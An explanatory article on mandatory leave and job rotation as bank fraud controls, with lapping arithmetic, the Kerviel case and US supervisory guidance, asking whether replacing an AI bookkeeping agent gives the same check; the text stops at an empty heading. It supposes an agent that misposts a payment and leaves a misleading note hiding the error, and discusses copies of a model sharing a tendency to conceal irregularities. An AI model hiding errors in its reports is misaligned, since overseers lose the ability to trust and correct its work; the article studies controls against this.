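# Mandatory leave and job rotation as fraud controls, and whether replacing an AI agent can do the same work

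## What do mandatory leave, job rotation and replacing an AI agent mean?

Mandatory leave requires an employee to stay away from their duties for an unbroken period, with no access to the employer's systems, while someone else does the work. Job rotation means moving people between posts so that nobody keeps the same duties for long. Banks value both as controls against employee fraud, though rotation also trains staff and provides cover for illness.

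Someone who steals money from an employer usually leaves a gap in the records, which others will find unless the thief keeps covering it. In lapping, for example, a clerk steals one customer's payment and hides the loss by crediting that customer with a later customer's payment, which creates a new gap to cover. The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions*, last revised in October 2025, is based on the claim that most internal frauds need the offender's constant presence to stay hidden. If the offender is away for long enough (US supervisors ask for two consecutive weeks), others may discover the fraud.

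Leave counts as mandatory leave only if the employee cannot log in while away. The Federal Reserve expects a bank to cut off remote access and to stop colleagues from carrying out the absent employee's instructions. It gives most weight to having another employee, the stand-in, process the absent employee's daily work. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at US banks and examines many of them, agrees. According to *Internal Routine and Controls*, a chapter of the FDIC's manual for its examiners, the benefits are "substantially, if not totally, eroded" when nobody takes over the duties. Without a stand-in, customers' queries pile up until the employee returns and deals with them.

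Rotation also puts someone else in the employee's job, and the Federal Reserve lets banks use it in place of leave. The FDIC wants auditors and senior officers to plan rotations without telling the staff concerned in advance, and to make each one long enough for errors or fraud to surface. A clerk who returns from leave can pick up where they left off, but after a rotation a colleague keeps the records while the clerk works in another post.

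Segregation of duties is easy to confuse with mandatory leave and job rotation. It splits a task so that no one person can complete a transaction alone. In the FDIC's example, a loan officer should do only one of three things: make a loan, pay out the money, or accept the repayments. The split applies to every transaction, and it fails if the people on either side of it collude or if a small office gives both halves to one person. Mandatory leave and job rotation keep the task whole but change who does it. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, lists separation of duties, job rotations and mandatory vacations as separate entries in the prevention checklist in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026).

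Audit is an examination of the work, and of the controls around it, by someone who does not do the work. The FDIC calls internal control and internal audit "related, but separate concepts", and wants auditors to have no part in running the controls they assess. A stand-in, by contrast, does the daily work, such as posting payments and answering customers, and may discover trouble because it interferes with that work.

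### The bookkeeping

Suppose a wholesaler sells $4,000 of timber on credit to a firm called Hart Joinery. It sends Hart an invoice, a document that states what Hart bought, how much it owes and when payment is due. Until Hart pays, the $4,000 is a receivable, meaning money a customer owes the business. The wholesaler keeps an account of each customer's invoices and payments, and these accounts together make up the customer ledger.

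When Hart pays, it also sends a remittance advice, a note listing the invoices the payment covers. A clerk uses the note to post the payment (enter it on Hart's account), which brings Hart's balance to zero. The bank keeps its own record of money in and out and sends the wholesaler a bank statement. Invoices, remittance advices and bank statements are source records, the evidence people use to make ledger entries, and they exist whether or not those entries are right.

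Reconciliation means comparing two records that should agree and explaining every difference. The wholesaler compares its cash records with the bank statement, and the total of its customer ledger with the general ledger, the master record behind the company's accounts. The FDIC likewise expects a bank's detailed records of loans and deposits to balance with its general ledger.

Comparing totals doesn't catch a payment posted to the wrong customer, though. If the clerk posts Hart's $4,000 to the account of another customer, Mill Lane Builders, the money is in the bank and every total agrees, but the two customers' accounts are wrong. Someone finds the mistake only by checking the remittance advice against the individual account, or when Hart calls to ask why it received a reminder for a bill it paid last month.

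### AI agents with access to the books

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. In an accounts department, those tools may give it access to the ledger, the inbox and sometimes the bank account. *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations* (Bacudo, 2026) describes one such product, which went on sale in July 2026. Its agents are designed to read invoices and match them against purchase orders, write to suppliers and customers, execute payouts and reconcile transactions, and to ask for human input when a decision falls outside preset limits. This description doesn't establish how well the agents do these tasks, but it does show one system holding several duties that a bank would try to assign to different people.

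Finance is still a small part of what agents do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions by an agent, such as a database query) made through its public interface for developers in late 2025 and early 2026. Software engineering accounted for nearly half, and finance for no more than a few per cent. The sample covers only one company's models and cannot show how many of the finance agents could change a ledger. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 314 organisations in September and October 2025 and found strong intent among finance leaders to invest in agents "despite early adoption".

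Some companies have already gone much further. Garner Health, a healthcare company with nearly 750 employees, has four people in accounting. In CFO Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, its finance chief, Jake Shuster, listed the work the company now generates through Claude, from bank reconciliations to the monthly close (finalising each month's accounts). Reconciliation is a check, so an AI system already does some of the checking at Garner.

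A human clerk who goes on leave takes their memory, character and habits with them, so the bank only has to take back the keys. In an AI agent these things are separate, and a firm can change one without changing the others.

The model is the trained AI system. Its weights, a very large set of numbers, determine how it responds to input, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one task to the next. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own instructions, working context and access. Ten instances with identical weights could post payments for ten branches of the wholesaler. The working context is the material an instance has at a given moment: its instructions, the documents it has opened and the results of its earlier actions. The instance can use only this material and what the model learned in training.

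Stored memory is whatever the system saves outside the context and loads later, often a plain file of notes. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give an instance access to the ledger or the bank account. The firm issues them and can revoke them. PYMNTS's *The $100 Million CFO's Playbook for Onboarding AI Agents* lists instant revocation and transaction caps among the safeguards becoming essential for agents that handle money.

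### Four ways to replace an agent

Suppose the wholesaler has an agent that posts customers' payments. In March the agent posts Hart's $4,000 to Mill Lane's account. It then notices that Hart still appears to owe money, and writes in its notes file, "Hart difference is timing, no action needed." This may have begun as a slip or as something worse, but the difference doesn't matter yet. The wholesaler decides to replace the agent, which could mean any of four things.

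An engineer could clear the agent's context. This removes the running conversation but not the notes file, so the next morning the agent loads the file and reads that Hart's difference is only timing. The engineer could instead shut the agent down and start a new instance of the same model. Technically this is close to the first option, since an instance with an empty context behaves much like a new one. In practice, a new start also gives the firm an occasion to issue fresh credentials, rewrite the instructions and withhold the old notes, though the firm may do none of these.

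The wholesaler could also switch to a different model, perhaps from another developer. This changes the weights, but the new model may still be given the old notes and will be given the old ledger. Finally, the firm could give a fresh instance the March invoices, remittance advices and bank statement, withhold the existing ledger and notes, and have it post the whole month again. This is called re-performance, which means doing a piece of work again independently, from source records, and comparing the result with the original. The comparison shows that $4,000 posted to Mill Lane's account in the old version is posted to Hart's in the new one.

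| | Weights | Working context | Stored memory | Credentials | Entries already in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the context | Same | Empty | Same | Same | Stay as they are |
| Start a new instance | Same | New | Same, unless the firm withholds it | Same, unless the firm reissues them | Stay as they are |
| Switch to a different model | Different | New | Same, unless the firm withholds it | Same, unless the firm reissues them | Stay as they are |
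| Have a fresh instance redo the work | Same or different | New, from source records only | Withheld | Read access to source records is enough | Face comparison with a second version |

The last column matters most for fraud. Clearing the context, starting a new instance and switching models all change which agent works on the books from then on, but Hart's account stays wrong until the successor happens to look at it and reports the error. Re-performance goes back over the old work. It doesn't require the first agent to stop, so it is a check that a firm can run with or without replacing the agent.

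### Disposition, and why a copy may be a poor stand-in

A disposition is how a model tends to act in a given kind of situation, such as whether it reports an irregularity or quietly works around it. Dispositions come largely from training and so are stored in the weights, although instructions and context can bring them out or suppress them.

They matter because an absence can expose a scheme in two ways. An outsider may complain, as Hart does when the reminder arrives, and this exposes the scheme as long as nobody explains the complaint away. The stand-in may also notice something wrong, but this helps only if the stand-in is willing to report it.

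There is good reason to expect that willingness from people. A colleague who covers the desk has their own character and interests. They get no share of the stolen money, and they risk being blamed for a shortage they did not cause. To keep the scheme going, a thief has to recruit them, which means confessing to someone who may report it to the manager. Some thieves do succeed in recruiting colleagues. Among the 2,402 cases that ACFE analysed, the median loss was $55,000 with a single perpetrator and $324,000 with three or more. Larger schemes may need more people, so the gap does not measure how much collusion adds to losses, but it does suggest how much a firm has at stake in its employees being separate people.

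A second instance of the same model might keep Hart's account wrong without being recruited or receiving any message from the first. If the weights incline the model to accept an unexplained difference, every copy has the same inclination. Whether and how often this happens is an empirical question. The fault may instead lie outside the weights. A dishonest manager may have written the agent's instructions, or a long and muddled context may have led it from one small error to the next. A fresh copy with clean instructions could then be about as independent as a new clerk. Dean Quiambao, a partner at the accounting firm Armanino, addressed the human side of this when he told CFO Upside that companies should control who can modify an agent's behaviour and separate the employees who configure AI tools from those who approve the accounting results.

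Copies of a model can also share a good disposition. If a model reliably reports irregularities, its copies will be conscientious stand-ins, perhaps more so than a junior clerk who is afraid to speak up. But such a model would seldom have hidden anything in the first place. A firm most needs an honest successor when something has already gone wrong with the first agent, which is also when a copy deserves the least trust, at least until someone finds the source of the fault.

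The comparison with human fraud is also limited because ACFE defines occupational fraud as the use of one's job for personal enrichment, and an AI agent has no personal wealth to increase. The comparison can still apply to a wrong or unauthorised entry that stays hidden only while someone keeps attending to it. When leave and rotation expose such entries, they do so because somebody else takes over the work. The question is whether they still work when the worker is an AI agent and the stand-in is a new instance of the same model, a different model, or a fresh instance that redoes the work from source records.

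## Why does a lapping scheme need its author at work every day?

A clerk who is lapping has to keep moving the gap from one customer's account to the next before a customer receives a reminder for a bill it has already paid. A single small gap may require one false entry a fortnight, but fifty gaps require several a day, and a clerk who is away can't make them in time.

### One stolen payment, posting by posting

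Suppose one clerk at the timber wholesaler opens the post, takes cheques to the bank and enters payments in the customer ledger. AccountingTools' *Lapping fraud definition* describes this as the easiest setting for lapping, since a thief would need an accomplice if the firm split these tasks. Four customers, Alder Homes, Birch & Sons, Corran Fencing and Dale Roofing, each owe $1,000, and each pays on the day its invoice falls due. The wholesaler's system sends a reminder to any customer whose account still shows a balance at the end of the tenth working day after the due date.

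On Monday 2 March Alder's payment arrives and the clerk keeps it. Alder's account still shows $1,000 owing, so a reminder will go out on the evening of 16 March. Birch's payment arrives that morning. The clerk pays it into the wholesaler's bank account but credits it to Alder. Alder's account is now clear, while Birch, which has paid, appears to owe $1,000. Two weeks later the clerk uses Corran's payment to clear Birch.

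| Date | Payment arrives from | Account the clerk credits | Account with a false $1,000 debt | Reminder due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Alder | None (the clerk keeps the money) | Alder | 16 March |
| 16 March | Birch | Alder | Birch | 30 March |
| 30 March | Corran | Birch | Corran | 13 April |
| 13 April | Dale | Corran | Dale | 27 April |

By the evening of 13 April, the four customers have paid a total of $4,000. The bank has received $3,000 of it, and the ledger wrongly shows Dale owing $1,000. The shortfall is still $1,000, as it was on 2 March, because each false posting closed one gap by opening another of the same size.

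The usual reconciliations don't reveal the theft, as with Hart's misposted payment. The stolen $1,000 is missing from both the wholesaler's records and the bank statement, so the totals still agree. A manager who looks for old unpaid debts won't find any either, since the false debt is always recent.

Real payments seldom match exactly. In AccountingTools' example, a clerk steals a $1,000 payment and covers it with another customer's $800, which leaves $200 open on the first account and $800 on the second. The total missing is still $1,000, but the clerk now has to track two gaps with two deadlines.

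### How much work the concealment takes

Let H be the total shortfall, s the average invoice, and T the tending interval, the longest time a scheme can go without attention before something reveals it. For lapping, T is the time that one gap can stay open, which is ten working days at the wholesaler. At any moment there are H/s open gaps. The clerk has to cover each one once every T days, so the number of false postings a day is about

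H / (s × T).

For Alder's $1,000 this gives 0.1 a day, or one every ten working days, as in the table. A $50,000 shortfall leaves fifty gaps, so the clerk must make 50,000 / (1,000 × 10) = 5 false postings a day. The size of the invoices matters as much as the sum stolen. Hiding the same $50,000 takes twenty false postings a day if the invoices are $250 each, and one if they are $5,000 each.

AccountingTools claims that lapping typically requires the thief to be involved every day, so the thief can't take any holiday. By this arithmetic, that is true of large schemes and of schemes built on small invoices, but a clerk who has taken only Alder's payment could take the following week off.

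Now suppose the clerk with fifty gaps goes away, and the deadlines fall evenly across the ten days. Five gaps reach their deadline each day. After an absence of L working days, the share of the open gaps that has come to light is

min(1, L/T),

meaning L/T or 1, whichever is smaller. After five days the wholesaler has sent reminders to 25 customers who have already paid. After ten days it has sent them to all fifty.

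T depends largely on how often a business lets its customers see their accounts. The next table keeps H at $50,000 and s at $1,000.

| Tending interval T (working days) | False postings a day | Gaps revealed after 5 days away | Gaps revealed after 10 days away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | All | All |
| 10 | 5 | 50% | All |
| 20 | 2.5 | 25% | 50% |
| 60 (roughly a quarter) | 0.8 | 8% | 17% |

If customers see their accounts only once a quarter, the clerk needs to make less than one false posting a day on average, and a two-week absence would reveal about a sixth of the gaps. Monthly statements would help that firm more than a longer mandatory leave, because customers would see their accounts more often.

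These figures assume that all gaps are the same size, that one incoming payment covers one gap, and that while the clerk is away, nobody else hides the gaps and the stand-in posts new payments to the right accounts. They also assume that the clerk waits until the last moment to cover each gap. This is the least realistic assumption, because a clerk who knows a holiday is coming can cover gaps early.

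Suppose eight $1,000 payments arrive each day and the clerk misposts all eight, always to the oldest gaps. With fifty gaps, none gets older than 50/8 = 6.25 days, so when the clerk leaves, each has at least 3.75 days left before it is noticed. The clerk can now safely take a long weekend. Five days away reveals a fifth of the gaps instead of half, and ten days away still reveals all of them. By preparing, the clerk can keep the gaps hidden during an absence shorter than T, but not during one as long as T unless someone else covers them.

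The number of payments arriving each day also limits how much a clerk can hide. With eight payments a day, the limit is 8 × $1,000 × 10 days = $80,000. If business slows to four payments a day, the limit falls to $40,000, and a clerk hiding $50,000 has ten $1,000 gaps that he can't cover.

Withum's *Lapping of Cash Receipts* describes a similar case at one of the accounting firm's audit clients. A bookkeeper began stealing cheques in early May and covered the thefts with later receipts. When collections fell in August, she still had to credit the customers who had paid, so she recorded deposits she had never made. She also prepared the bank reconciliation, where she listed the missing sums as deposits in transit, meaning money paid in that the bank has yet to credit. This hid the shortfall in August, but it left a false entry in a record that someone else might read.

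Lapping schemes also tend to grow. According to AGA's *Accounts Receivable (Receipts)*, guidance from an association of government accountants, they often collapse when the thief can no longer keep up with the number of covering transactions. Joseph Wells, the founder of ACFE, makes the same point in the Journal of Accountancy's *Lapping It Up* (2002) and adds that lapping tends to increase "at exponential rates". The bookkeeping doesn't require this growth, because covering a gap leaves H unchanged and H rises only when the clerk steals again. The growth Wells describes comes from thieves who find that the first theft worked and take more.

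### Exposure through outsiders and through the stand-in

Suppose the clerk is away on 30 March. Corran's payment arrives, and the stand-in credits it to Corran's account. That leaves Birch's balance uncovered, so Birch gets a reminder that evening. Birch calls the next day to say it paid on 16 March. The stand-in finds Birch's remittance advice, sees that the money went to Alder's account, and asks why.

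Outsiders expose the scheme this way, and they may be banks or counterparties as well as customers. The stand-in needs only the patience to look into the complaint, not special skill or suspicion. AGA lists taxpayers' complaints about non-payment notices as a warning sign, and advises checking for lapping whenever a customer says they have paid a balance that still shows as outstanding.

Some customers will ignore a wrong reminder. Suppose each has a one in five chance of calling, independently of the others. The probability that 25 reminders produce at least one call is then 1 − 0.8²⁵, or more than 99%. With a single open gap, the risk is 20%. Large schemes therefore need more work and are also more likely to fail when the work stops.

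If the stand-in only tells Birch that the clerk will call back a week from Monday, the clerk can still explain the complaint away. AccountingTools warns that a thief may also intercept and destroy customers' statements, which in effect lengthens T.

A stand-in can expose the scheme without anyone complaining. At Withum's client, a new controller (the manager in charge of the accounts) started in early December. Within a day or two she asked for the bank reconciliations and saw deposits from August still in transit. She asked the bookkeeper about them, who offered to look into it in the morning, then called in sick and never came back. The bookkeeper had not been on leave, so the case doesn't test the effect of an absence, but it shows how quickly a newcomer can spot an entry that its author has stopped thinking about.

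The formula min(1, L/T) covers only exposure through outsiders. A stand-in might report a false posting on the first morning or never, depending on what they look at, how well they understand it and whether they are willing to speak up.

*The Lap Trap*, a 2018 newsletter for public bodies from the Idaho State Controller's Office, claims that lapping is usually discovered when the employee leaves or falls ill, but it gives no figures. In the one case it describes, a utility clerk used later cheques to cover cash missing from her drawer, and an audit found the shortage.

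An author can also keep a scheme going without being there. Wells tells of Nelson, the chief programmer at a bank in New Orleans, who took $15,000 from a customer's balance and programmed the bank's computers to roll the shortage from account to account. The bank printed customers' statements on different days of the month, and the program, which ran on a 29-day cycle, was meant to move the shortage out of each account before that customer's next statement. The scheme lasted about nine months and grew to $150,000 across thousands of accounts, until February, which had only 28 days. Customers came in with statements whose opening balances didn't match the previous month's closing balances.

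Nelson's scheme needed as much upkeep as any other, but the program did it. Until February he could have taken two weeks off with little risk. Sending him away would have exposed the fraud only if somebody had also stopped the program or read it.

### False trades at Société Générale

Concealment can require the same kind of work even when nobody has stolen anything. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, made unauthorised bets on stock market indices and hid them behind trades that did not exist. His whole desk had a risk limit of €125 million, but by 18 January 2008 he had built up a position of €49 billion. Closing it left the bank with an overall loss of €4.9 billion. *Mission Green* (2008), the report by the bank's internal inspectors, describes how he hid the position. The inspectors found no sign that he had embezzled money, though the bets raised the official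 results on which his bonus depended.

When Kerviel bought futures (contracts to buy at a set price on a later date), he also entered a false trade in the opposite direction. The bank's risk systems added the two together and showed almost no risk. But the bank eventually asks the other party to a trade to confirm it or pay for it, so Kerviel had to cancel each false trade before then and enter a new one to keep hiding the risk of his real position.

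The inspectors counted 947 false trades of this kind. They also found 115 transactions, entered as matching purchases and sales, that hid profits he had already made, and at least nine false accounting adjustments. The figure of 947 is approximate because the inspectors could not be sure their list was complete, and because 358 of the trades did not name the other party, so a few of those may have been honest mistakes.

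Each type of false entry had its own tending interval, which depended on the check that Kerviel was trying to avoid:

- For trades with a start date about a month away, the bank asked for confirmation only around five days before that date.
- Société Générale compared its books with those of Click Options, a subsidiary, once a month, so false trades with Click Options could last until then.
- Trades with a placeholder instead of a named counterparty could stay until staff asked about them.
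- The bank reviewed the accounting adjustments at the end of the month. Kerviel entered one on 13 August 2007 and another on 21 August, and both were gone on 31 August.

He also had to answer questions, and he used forged emails seven times. He varied his methods so that he would seldom face the same control staff twice. The inspectors wrote that managing the false entries "probably constituted a major workload for JK", on top of his ordinary job.

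The bank had an interest in presenting Kerviel as a skilled deceiver, but he agreed with it on the central fact. According to the trial court's judgment (Tribunal de grande instance de Paris, *Jugement*, 2010), he told the police at once that he had entered false trades, cancelled them and entered new ones. He also conceded that his managers would have made him cut his positions if they had seen them without the false trades that hid them.

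Because Kerviel was at work to answer them, outsiders' questions did not expose his fraud. In November 2007 the derivatives exchange Eurex sent the bank two letters about his trading. The bank's compliance staff passed his explanations to his manager, who did not react, and the answers went back to Eurex.

Kerviel was also at work when the scheme failed. At the start of January 2008, he moved eight false trades from Click Options to Baader, a small German broker, to avoid the monthly comparison. The size of the exposure to Baader then triggered an alert. Staff questioned him on 8 January, and he cancelled the trades the next day. But the accounting division had already received its copy of the data on 8 January to calculate how much capital the bank needed, and the eight trades appeared in the results a week later. Kerviel produced an email in the name of a Deutsche Bank trader to show that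 the trades were real. His manager's superior asked that trader, who had made none of the trades.

The head of the Delta One desk had already formally raised Kerviel's failure to take holidays four times, twice in annual appraisals, and had accepted Kerviel's explanation that his father had died. The inspectors listed the untaken leave as one of the lesser signs that managers had missed. Kerviel himself gave it more weight, partly as a defence, since he was arguing that his superiors must have known what he was doing. The judgment records that, in police custody, he listed the warnings that should have alerted his managers, including that he had taken no leave in 2007 (in fact he took four days).

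If he had been away for two weeks, the control staff would have taken their questions to somebody else, and he could not have replaced the trades that were due to expire. But on the evening before he left, he could have entered a false trade with a distant start date, and the bank would not have sought confirmation for more than three weeks. His absence would then have exposed him only through his other false entries, or if a stand-in had looked at his positions.

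The inspectors also suspected that Kerviel had help. A trading assistant had entered almost 15% of the false trades, and on 31 December 2007 had sent Kerviel an email whose subject line gave a figure close to his hidden profit. The inspectors could not question the assistant because of the criminal investigation, and left the courts to decide whether he had colluded. The assistant denied any complicity, the Mail & Guardian reported. His lawyer said the bank dismissed him for "professional misconduct" (Los Angeles Times, *French bank fires Kerviel assistant*, 2008).

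The allegation did not lead to a trial. Transparency International BiH's *Trader faces trial over alleged $7B fraud* (2009), a repost of a news report, quotes the bank's lawyer as saying that the investigation had cleared the assistant of charges. The judgment supports this, since Kerviel was the only defendant. The court convicted him in 2010. France's highest court later upheld the verdict but overturned the order to pay the bank €4.9 billion, according to JURIST's *France top court jails ‘rogue trader’ Kerviel, overturns fine* (2014).

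An assistant who enters a false trade on a trader's instructions may not know that it is false. This is a practical reason for the Federal Reserve's rule that colleagues must not carry out an absent employee's instructions. Otherwise, a trader on leave could keep the scheme going by phoning instructions to innocent colleagues.

### Which schemes need tending

Lapping and Kerviel's trades both depend on false entries that expire. Many frauds don't, and an absence does little against them.

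| Tending need | Examples | What the author must keep doing | Likely effect of two weeks away |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Lapping; false trades that the author cancels and replaces | Make new false entries before each deadline and answer queries | Deadlines pass, and queries reach someone else |
| Low | Fictitious vendors; kickbacks | Send an occasional invoice or answer a rare query | The fraud may pause, but little comes to light |
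| None | A single unrecorded theft; a completed write-off | Nothing | None |

Suppose an employee invents a supplier, sends the firm invoices in its name and collects the payments. Once the firm has paid, the invoice and the payment match, and no customer is waiting for a missing credit. If the employee goes on holiday, the next invoice arrives later. A stand-in might wonder why nobody has met this supplier, but has no particular reason to ask.

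A kickback, in which a supplier secretly pays a purchasing manager to award it a contract, leaves even less evidence. The firm's books show a real purchase from a real company, perhaps at too high a price, and both people who know about the payment want to keep it quiet. While the manager is away, a stand-in might discover that the price is high, but only by seeking new quotes instead of reordering from the usual supplier.

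A single theft may need no further attention. *Small Business Fraud* (Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 2002) describes the simplest form of skimming, in which an employee pockets a customer's payment and never records it. If the payment was for a cash sale with no invoice, no account shows a debt and nobody will send a reminder. But if the customer had an account, as Alder did, the debt still shows as unpaid, and the thief has to start lapping or find another way to clear it.

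AccountingTools warns that a thief may try to end a lapping scheme by writing off the missing amount with a credit memo, a document that reduces what a customer owes. If the clerk issues Dale a credit memo for $1,000, the false debt disappears and no more false postings are needed. An auditor may later question the credit memo, which stays in the records, but no customer will complain about it. A clerk who can approve credit memos and knows the date of the next compulsory holiday can therefore end the scheme's need for daily work before leaving the office.

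## Why do bank supervisors ask for two consecutive weeks of absence?

US bank supervisors ask for two consecutive weeks because they believe most embezzlers have to be at work to keep their thefts hidden. The Federal Reserve treats two weeks as a minimum but doesn't explain why it chose two instead of one or three. Its conditions do show how it wants banks to use the time.

### The 1996 letter and the 2025 revision

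On 20 December 1996 the Federal Reserve Board sent letter SR 96-37 to the heads of supervision at the regional Reserve Banks, asking them to forward the attached guidance to every domestic and foreign banking organisation they supervised. The Board was responding to "recent events involving significant trading losses caused by illegal activities", but it named no bank or trader. It argued in one sentence that fraud needs the wrongdoer's continual presence.

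Supervisors had been making this argument for years. California's superintendent of banks explained in a June 1985 letter that a large embezzlement usually requires the embezzler's constant presence to manipulate records, answer customers' queries and otherwise prevent detection. The state's bank regulator, the Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (DFPI), still publishes the letter as *Two-Week Absence Policy* (1985). A March 2015 chapter of the FDIC's manual for examiners gives the same three reasons in almost the same words. The agencies probably took the argument from each other or from a common source, so their agreement is only weak evidence that it is true. None of them offers figures to support it.

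The California letter was about embezzlement, whereas the Federal Reserve was responding to trading losses, which may involve no theft. Kerviel's case suggests that the argument for mandatory absence also applies to trading.

The Federal Reserve revised the attachment on 1 October 2025 for reasons unrelated to leave. It says it was removing references to reputational risk, the danger that a loss of public confidence will harm a bank. It had announced in June 2025 that its examination programmes would no longer include this risk. According to its *Commercial Bank Examination Manual* (2026), staff edited more than two dozen sections to match, including the one on required absences.

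### What the bank has to do with the two weeks

A bank first decides which posts are sensitive. The Federal Reserve wants it to consider all employees, then concentrate on those who can execute transactions, sign for the bank or access its books, and on anyone who can influence those activities. It singles out trading and wire transfers (electronic payments between banks), especially where the same person also reconciles the records. Covering a post for two weeks is disruptive, so it makes sense to start with the people who could both take money and hide the loss.

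The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gives its examiners a more practical way to find these posts. Its handbook booklet *Internal Control* (2001) has them ask whether someone in the post could enter false information or gain control of assets, whether normal controls would promptly reveal an irregularity, and whether the person could conceal one. The OCC lists computer programmers as well as traders among the people who might hold such posts, a list that would have included Nelson, the New Orleans bank programmer. The FDIC asks banks to apply the two weeks to all officers and employees, so banks don't have to choose which posts to cover.

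The two weeks have to be consecutive because a thief can use the time between two shorter absences to cover up what the first one exposed. At the timber wholesaler, one week away reveals at most half of the lapping clerk's gaps, and the clerk then has months to explain away the complaints before the second week. The OCC asks for the absence every year, while the Federal Reserve's letter and its attachment give no frequency.

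Some employees should be away for longer than two weeks, because the Federal Reserve also wants the absence to last until all pending transactions have cleared. A trade clears when the two sides have exchanged the money and securities they owe each other. Suppose a trader enters a false trade on the evening before a two-week absence, with settlement due in fifteen working days. Settlement will fail because there is nobody on the other side, but the trader returns after ten working days and has five days left to cancel the trade.

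Taken literally, the condition would keep someone who trades six-month contracts away from the desk for six months. The Federal Reserve doesn't discuss such cases, but it also asks that the absence be long enough for independent monitoring of the transactions that the employee initiates or processes. It doesn't specify who should do the monitoring or how. Someone from another department could phone the counterparty named on every open trade, and would discover a false one on the first day, whatever its settlement date. One enquiry of this kind, to a trader at Deutsche Bank, disproved Kerviel's explanation of his last false trades. Monitoring can therefore expose a scheme that can go untended for longer than the absence, provided that the person doing it checks with outsiders instead of relying on the bank's own records.

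The employee must also have no access to the work, either in person or electronically. The lapping clerk might need only a few minutes on a laptop to make the day's five false postings. The FDIC is less strict than the Federal Reserve. It advises managers to consider suspending or restricting an absent employee's access, and at a minimum to consider monitoring and reporting any remote access. If a bank only monitored access, the clerk could continue making false postings, but the bank would have a record of payments being posted during the clerk's leave.

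An employee on leave whose account has been shut off can still phone a colleague with instructions, which the Federal Reserve treats as indirect access. The bank depends on the colleague to refuse, and a colleague who doesn't know the rule will probably help. This may be one reason the Federal Reserve asks banks to give the procedures to all employees, including those in non-sensitive posts, and to record that they have received and acknowledged them.

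Meanwhile, the stand-in processes the absent employee's work each day, and the Federal Reserve expects this to reveal any unusual activity. California DFPI shares the FDIC's concern about work left undone. One reason for concern is that if nobody posts payments for two weeks, customers who paid will appear to owe money, and a clerk who has been stealing payments can return and blame the backlog for every false debt.

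The last condition is that exceptions be rare and documented. The Federal Reserve's *Suggested Transmittal Letter*, a model letter for sending the guidance to banks' chief executives, applies the rule "with few exceptions". The Federal Reserve wants managers to document each waiver, and internal auditors to know who has one and why. Thieves have a strong reason to ask for a waiver, and a manager who likes them may grant it. The head of Kerviel's desk accepted his explanation for taking so little leave. If the bank had sent that explanation to its auditors as a waiver request, someone who did not depend on Kerviel's profits would have had to consider it.

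The Federal Reserve also wants internal auditors to check that the bank follows its own procedures and to look for ways around the rule, such as a remote log-in left active.

### Rotation and other substitutes

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC both accept a combination of leave and rotation, as well as either one alone. An employee with only one week of holiday left could take it and then work in another department for a week, which makes two consecutive weeks away from their usual work. During the second week, however, the employee is back in the building and can easily ask a colleague to make a posting. The bank therefore has to withdraw the employee's old access rights when the rotation begins, and colleagues have to refuse the employee's instructions.

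The Federal Reserve suggests that some institutions, particularly smaller ones, have employees exchange assignments continuously throughout the year. It describes this rotation as a compensating control, meaning one that makes up for a missing control, and the aim is to avoid an undue burden on the bank or its staff.

The Federal Reserve sets no timetable for continuous rotation, but the timetable determines how much the rotation can expose. Suppose n clerks share n customer ledgers and move to the next ledger every w weeks. Each clerk is then away from any one ledger for

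(n − 1) × w weeks

at a time. Three clerks who move every week are away from each ledger for two weeks. Two clerks who swap every week are away for only one, which is too short to reveal all of a lapping clerk's gaps if the tending interval is ten working days. Swapping every two weeks would solve this without a third clerk.

Continuous rotation also brings the thief back at regular intervals. If customers see their accounts only once a month, the tending interval is about twenty working days, so a thief among the three clerks could cover every gap during one week at the ledger and then leave it for two. The scheme would continue unless one of the other two clerks noticed a false posting. They are more likely to notice than an occasional stand-in, because between them they work on the ledger two weeks out of three and know what it normally looks like.

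The FDIC also allows other substitutes. A bank without a two-week policy should have "appropriate compensating controls" and enforce them strictly, but the FDIC's passage on vacation policies doesn't list any. In its examination questions, the OCC has examiners check whether a bank has either periodic unannounced rotation or a vacation rule that ensures at least two weeks' absence. Elsewhere in the same booklet, though, it lists the annual two-week absence as something a bank's controls should include.

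### What "required" means

"Required" in the title of the Federal Reserve's guidance refers to what a bank should require of its employees, not to a legal requirement. The document is supervisory guidance, not a statute or regulation, and most of its sentences describe what a bank "should" do or what supervisors would expect.

California DFPI's 1985 letter states that no state statute or regulation explicitly required two consecutive weeks of vacation, but that the department considered the policy a matter of safe and sound banking. Examiners had instructions to list violations in their reports and discuss them with senior management, and a violation could lead to regulatory action. The enquirer seems to have asked when an employee's right to the two weeks would "vest", or become something the employee could claim. The department had no opinion on this, because it had adopted the policy to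 protect the bank.

A bank can therefore ignore the two weeks without breaking a specific law, but doing so may count against it in an examination. When a bank's policy falls short, the FDIC tells its examiners to explain the benefits of a two-week absence to senior management and the board, and to encourage the board to review the policy and any exceptions every year. Examiners should discuss significant deficiencies in the policy, or in the controls that replace it, in their report and take them into account in the bank's management rating, which is one part of the score that US supervisors give each bank for its overall condition.

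The binding rules on internal control are more general. Under a federal regulation that the OCC enforces, a national bank should have controls suited to its size and risks, with clear lines of responsibility, effective risk assessment and adequate procedures to safeguard its assets. The OCC's description of these standards does not mention leave. If a bank fails to meet them, the OCC may ask for a plan to correct the weaknesses, and must order the correction if the bank does not submit a satisfactory plan. A missing absence policy could contribute to such an order. The OCC published its booklet in January 2001 and still lists it for national banks and, in general, for the federal branches of foreign banks.

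The Federal Reserve has similar powers. According to *Management Activities and Internal Controls* (2021), part of its examination manual, it handles less serious problems through informal agreements and serious ones through written agreements or orders to stop a practice. Directors can also face civil penalties for unsafe and unsound actions, even if they broke no banking law. A missing leave policy seems unlikely to lead to a penalty by itself, since the Federal Reserve allows waivers and substitutes and treats absence as only one part of an adequate control system. It would look much worse after a large fraud that two weeks' leave might have exposed.

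### Unannounced leave in India

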